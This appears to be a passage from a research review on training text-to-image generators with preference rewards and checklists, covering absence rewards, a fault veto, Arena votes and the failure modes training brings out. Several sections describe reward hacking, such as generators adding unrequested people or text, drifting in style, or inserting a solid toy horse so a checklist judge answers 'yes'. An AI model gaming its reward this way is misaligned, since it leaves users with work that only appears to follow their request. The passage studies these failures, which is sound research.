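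The questions are worded so that "yes" always means the image complies, as in "Is the image free of spoons?" This avoids the fixed-yes rule's error, but Elfatairy and colleagues found that some judges answered "yes" far too often when the wording was negative, so an absence reward could miss violations.

The absence reward applies only to strict prompts, which made up about 31% of the total. One example is "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". The prompt "cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, so penalising a sofa or a garden would make the image duller without making it more faithful. When the researchers applied the reward to every prompt, the background of one generated image became a flat white field. The win rate with the Arena preference model was 60.5%, compared with 64.2% when the reward applied only to strict prompts.

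The rule depends on sorting the prompts correctly. In the check against human labels on 400 prompts, the classifier missed 22 of the 122 that people considered strict and labelled 20 others strict by mistake. The absence reward is turned off for neutral prompts, even those that explicitly ban something. If such a prompt includes "no spoon", a violation can be caught only if the presence checklist happens to include a question about the spoon.

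On FLUX.2-dev, adding the absence reward raised the win rate by 5.3 and 7.4 points in two columns of the table, but by only 0.4 in the other two. On the 791 outside prompts, it added less than a point. The results were better with a second generator, Ideogram-4, where the win rate rose by 1.3 to 15.2 points across the four comparisons. The reward seems to help, but how much varies a good deal with the generator, the preference model and the judge.

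#### The audit and the veto

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures of the version trained on all three rewards and found two recurring faults. The generator added text that nobody had requested, such as garbled letters on a napkin, and it replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. When one prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept to that style, but the trained one produced something closer to a photograph.

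The researchers built a detector for each fault. The text detector uses a single image. The style detector compares the image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt and identifies which looks more like a photograph, because style drift is hard to judge from one image. The style detector applies only to prompts that call for a non-photographic style.

A detected fault cancels any credit for being attractive:

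*z*′ = *z* − *v* × max(*z*, 0)

Here *z* is the normalised preference score, and *v* is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 if not. An attractive image with *z* = 1.5 and garbled text drops to 0, while an unattractive one with *z* = −0.5 keeps its score. An image without faults gets no bonus, because a bonus would give the generator another score to exploit. In a test with a bonus, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

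The veto did not raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without it. Averaging the trained weights of the versions with and without the veto raised the win rate to 66.0%. The version with the veto had clearly lost to the original generator on 234 prompts and the version without it on 204, but only 92 of those prompts were the same, so each version could make up for some of the other's weaknesses. The veto seems to have helped with text, since clean lettering accounted for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without it.

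#### The live votes

Arena users then compared images from the trained generators with those from other systems, without knowing which system made each image. FLUX.2-dev's Arena score rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the three rewards and to 1,202 with the averaged version. A 69-point lead means that people would choose the averaged version's image over the original's about 60% of the time. Each score is uncertain by about 14 points, so the gain is clear, though its exact size is uncertain. Ideogram-4 started from a higher score and gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes against its original version.

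These votes measure how much people liked the images, and the offline verdicts from Gemini and GPT-5.4 combined faithfulness with quality. People didn't check the images one requirement at a time in either test, so the results don't show how many more requirements the trained generators meet. The live test also left out the version trained on preference alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the checklists.

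### Failures that training brings out

Across the training studies, generators raised their scores while leaving out details, adding objects, text or people, changing the style, or damaging the structure of objects. Some of these changes still fit the prompt, and they didn't all come from the same rewards.

#### Missing details

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on votes from HPDv3 and found that it tended to score an attractive image with a small mismatch to the prompt above a plainer one that followed the prompt exactly.

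Telling voters to put faithfulness first may not be enough to prevent this. In the Qwen report, Xu and colleagues describe votes in which annotators had to consider the match with the prompt first. With good generators, both images usually matched, so most votes depended on texture and beauty. A model trained on such votes gets few examples in which faithfulness decides the winner.

#### Unrequested objects and text

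In the October study, training on preference alone led to generic decoration. The garbled text appeared even with both checklists in place, although the absence checklist for strict prompts covers unrequested details. Unrequested text is a clear fault on a napkin that should be blank, but extra flowers may be what the user would have wanted if the prompt was open.

#### People nobody asked for

In one example from *AutoRubric-T2I*, the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Liu and colleagues also found unrequested people in images from late in training, with examples from step 780.

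These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. They may also reflect the same bias, because both reward models learned from HPDv3's votes and both studies trained SD3.5-Medium. The voters may have liked pictures with people in them.

Liu and colleagues used PickScore as an independent check during training. Its scores rose with their own reward at first, then levelled off or fell, which is a useful warning sign. But PickScore was also trained on preference votes, so it could easily fail to detect the same missing details as their reward.

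#### Changes of style

The October study's generator drifted towards photographs, while Liu and colleagues' drifted towards anime, so preference training doesn't always favour the same style. Turning a requested storybook illustration into a photograph clearly broke a requirement of the prompt. The drift towards anime may not have broken any, because it appeared when the prompt hadn't asked for realism.

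*AutoRubric-T2I* reports that training on HPSv3 lowered the style score on UniGenBench++ from 87.6 to 81.2 with short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 with long ones.

Training on preference scores can also shift a generator's colours. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small generator Janus-Pro-1B on several rewards. With HPS, a preference-based reward, its images became vivid and oversaturated. Adding a reward from an object detector only partly reduced this effect.

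Training settings, as well as the reward, can cause a generator to lose a style. Guidance is a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. When Xu and colleagues trained their generator without it, the generator gradually lost its ability to reproduce styles and well-known faces, even as its reward scores rose steadily. They solved this by using guidance to produce the images but leaving it out of the update.

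#### Damaged objects

Hong and colleagues found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head in generated images, whichever reward they used for training. To see why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with an intact and a damaged image for the same prompt, and scored them with several reward models.

| Reward | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Damaged image scored higher |
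|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Model trained to judge the match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

The object detector and the prompt-matching model mostly gave the damaged and undamaged images the same score, probably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. HPS scored the damaged image higher almost as often as it did the undamaged one. Tied scores don't push training to repair the damage, and a higher score for the damaged image encourages more of it.

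Hong and colleagues then added a reward based on whether a vision-language model detects unrealistic damage in an image. Combined with HPS, it raised the realism score on a separate test from 0.45 to 0.58, lowered the beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55, and barely changed the score for consistency with the prompt, so repairing objects and following the prompt seem to need separate rewards.

### When the checklist becomes the target

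A generator can also exploit a checklist. One prompt in the October study was for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on preference and presence, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such additions make the requested concept easier to recognise. A judge checking for toys is more likely to answer "yes" to a solid horse than to a wisp of steam, even though the horse contradicts the prompt.

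Hong and colleagues saw a related effect when training on either the detector or the prompt-matching model. The generator produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. The objects matched the prompt better, but the images were less varied and less realistic.

How a checklist's answers are combined also affects what the generator learns. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained one version of the generator without the rule that marks questions about an object as failed when the object is absent. That version won 45.8% of comparisons with the version trained with the rule.

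Even with that rule, an average over 18 questions can hide one serious failure. The Qwen reward model prioritizes the presence and number of objects, followed by their attributes, positions and actions. An image with the wrong objects or the wrong number of them gets a low score however well it does on the rest.

Xu and colleagues combined this reward with one for beauty and one for portraits, again normalising each separately. The portrait reward partly measures how attractive a face is, so it could strengthen the bias that Mannering and colleagues found. The finished generator had an Arena score of 1,193, up from 1,115, a gap at which the higher-scoring model would win about 61% of votes. However, the training also included a later stage that merged separate models for making and editing images. On the team's own benchmark, the score for matching the prompt rose by 1.6 points and the score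 for creative generation by 6.7.

When the researchers trained the Qwen generator on all 40 steps of image generation, it began exploiting even carefully designed rewards within a few rounds, and the images got worse. Training on only some steps, mostly the early ones that settle the layout, slowed this down.

*AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the separate checklist for each prompt with one fixed set of criteria. A vision-language model is shown 256 pairs of images with people's votes and writes possible reasons for each vote. A statistical procedure keeps the reasons that best predict the votes as criteria and gives each a weight. The reward is the weighted sum of the judge's probabilities of answering "yes" on each criterion. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a generator trained this way scored 62.7, compared with 58.8 after training on HPSv3.

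Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and picked the one from *AutoRubric-T2I* 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points, treats all 600 choices as independent, but with only 20 prompts, a different set of prompts could change the result by more than that. The criteria also come from votes. If voters rarely notice a spoon that the prompt forbids, a criterion about forbidden objects will barely help predict their choices, and the procedure may give it a low weight or drop it.
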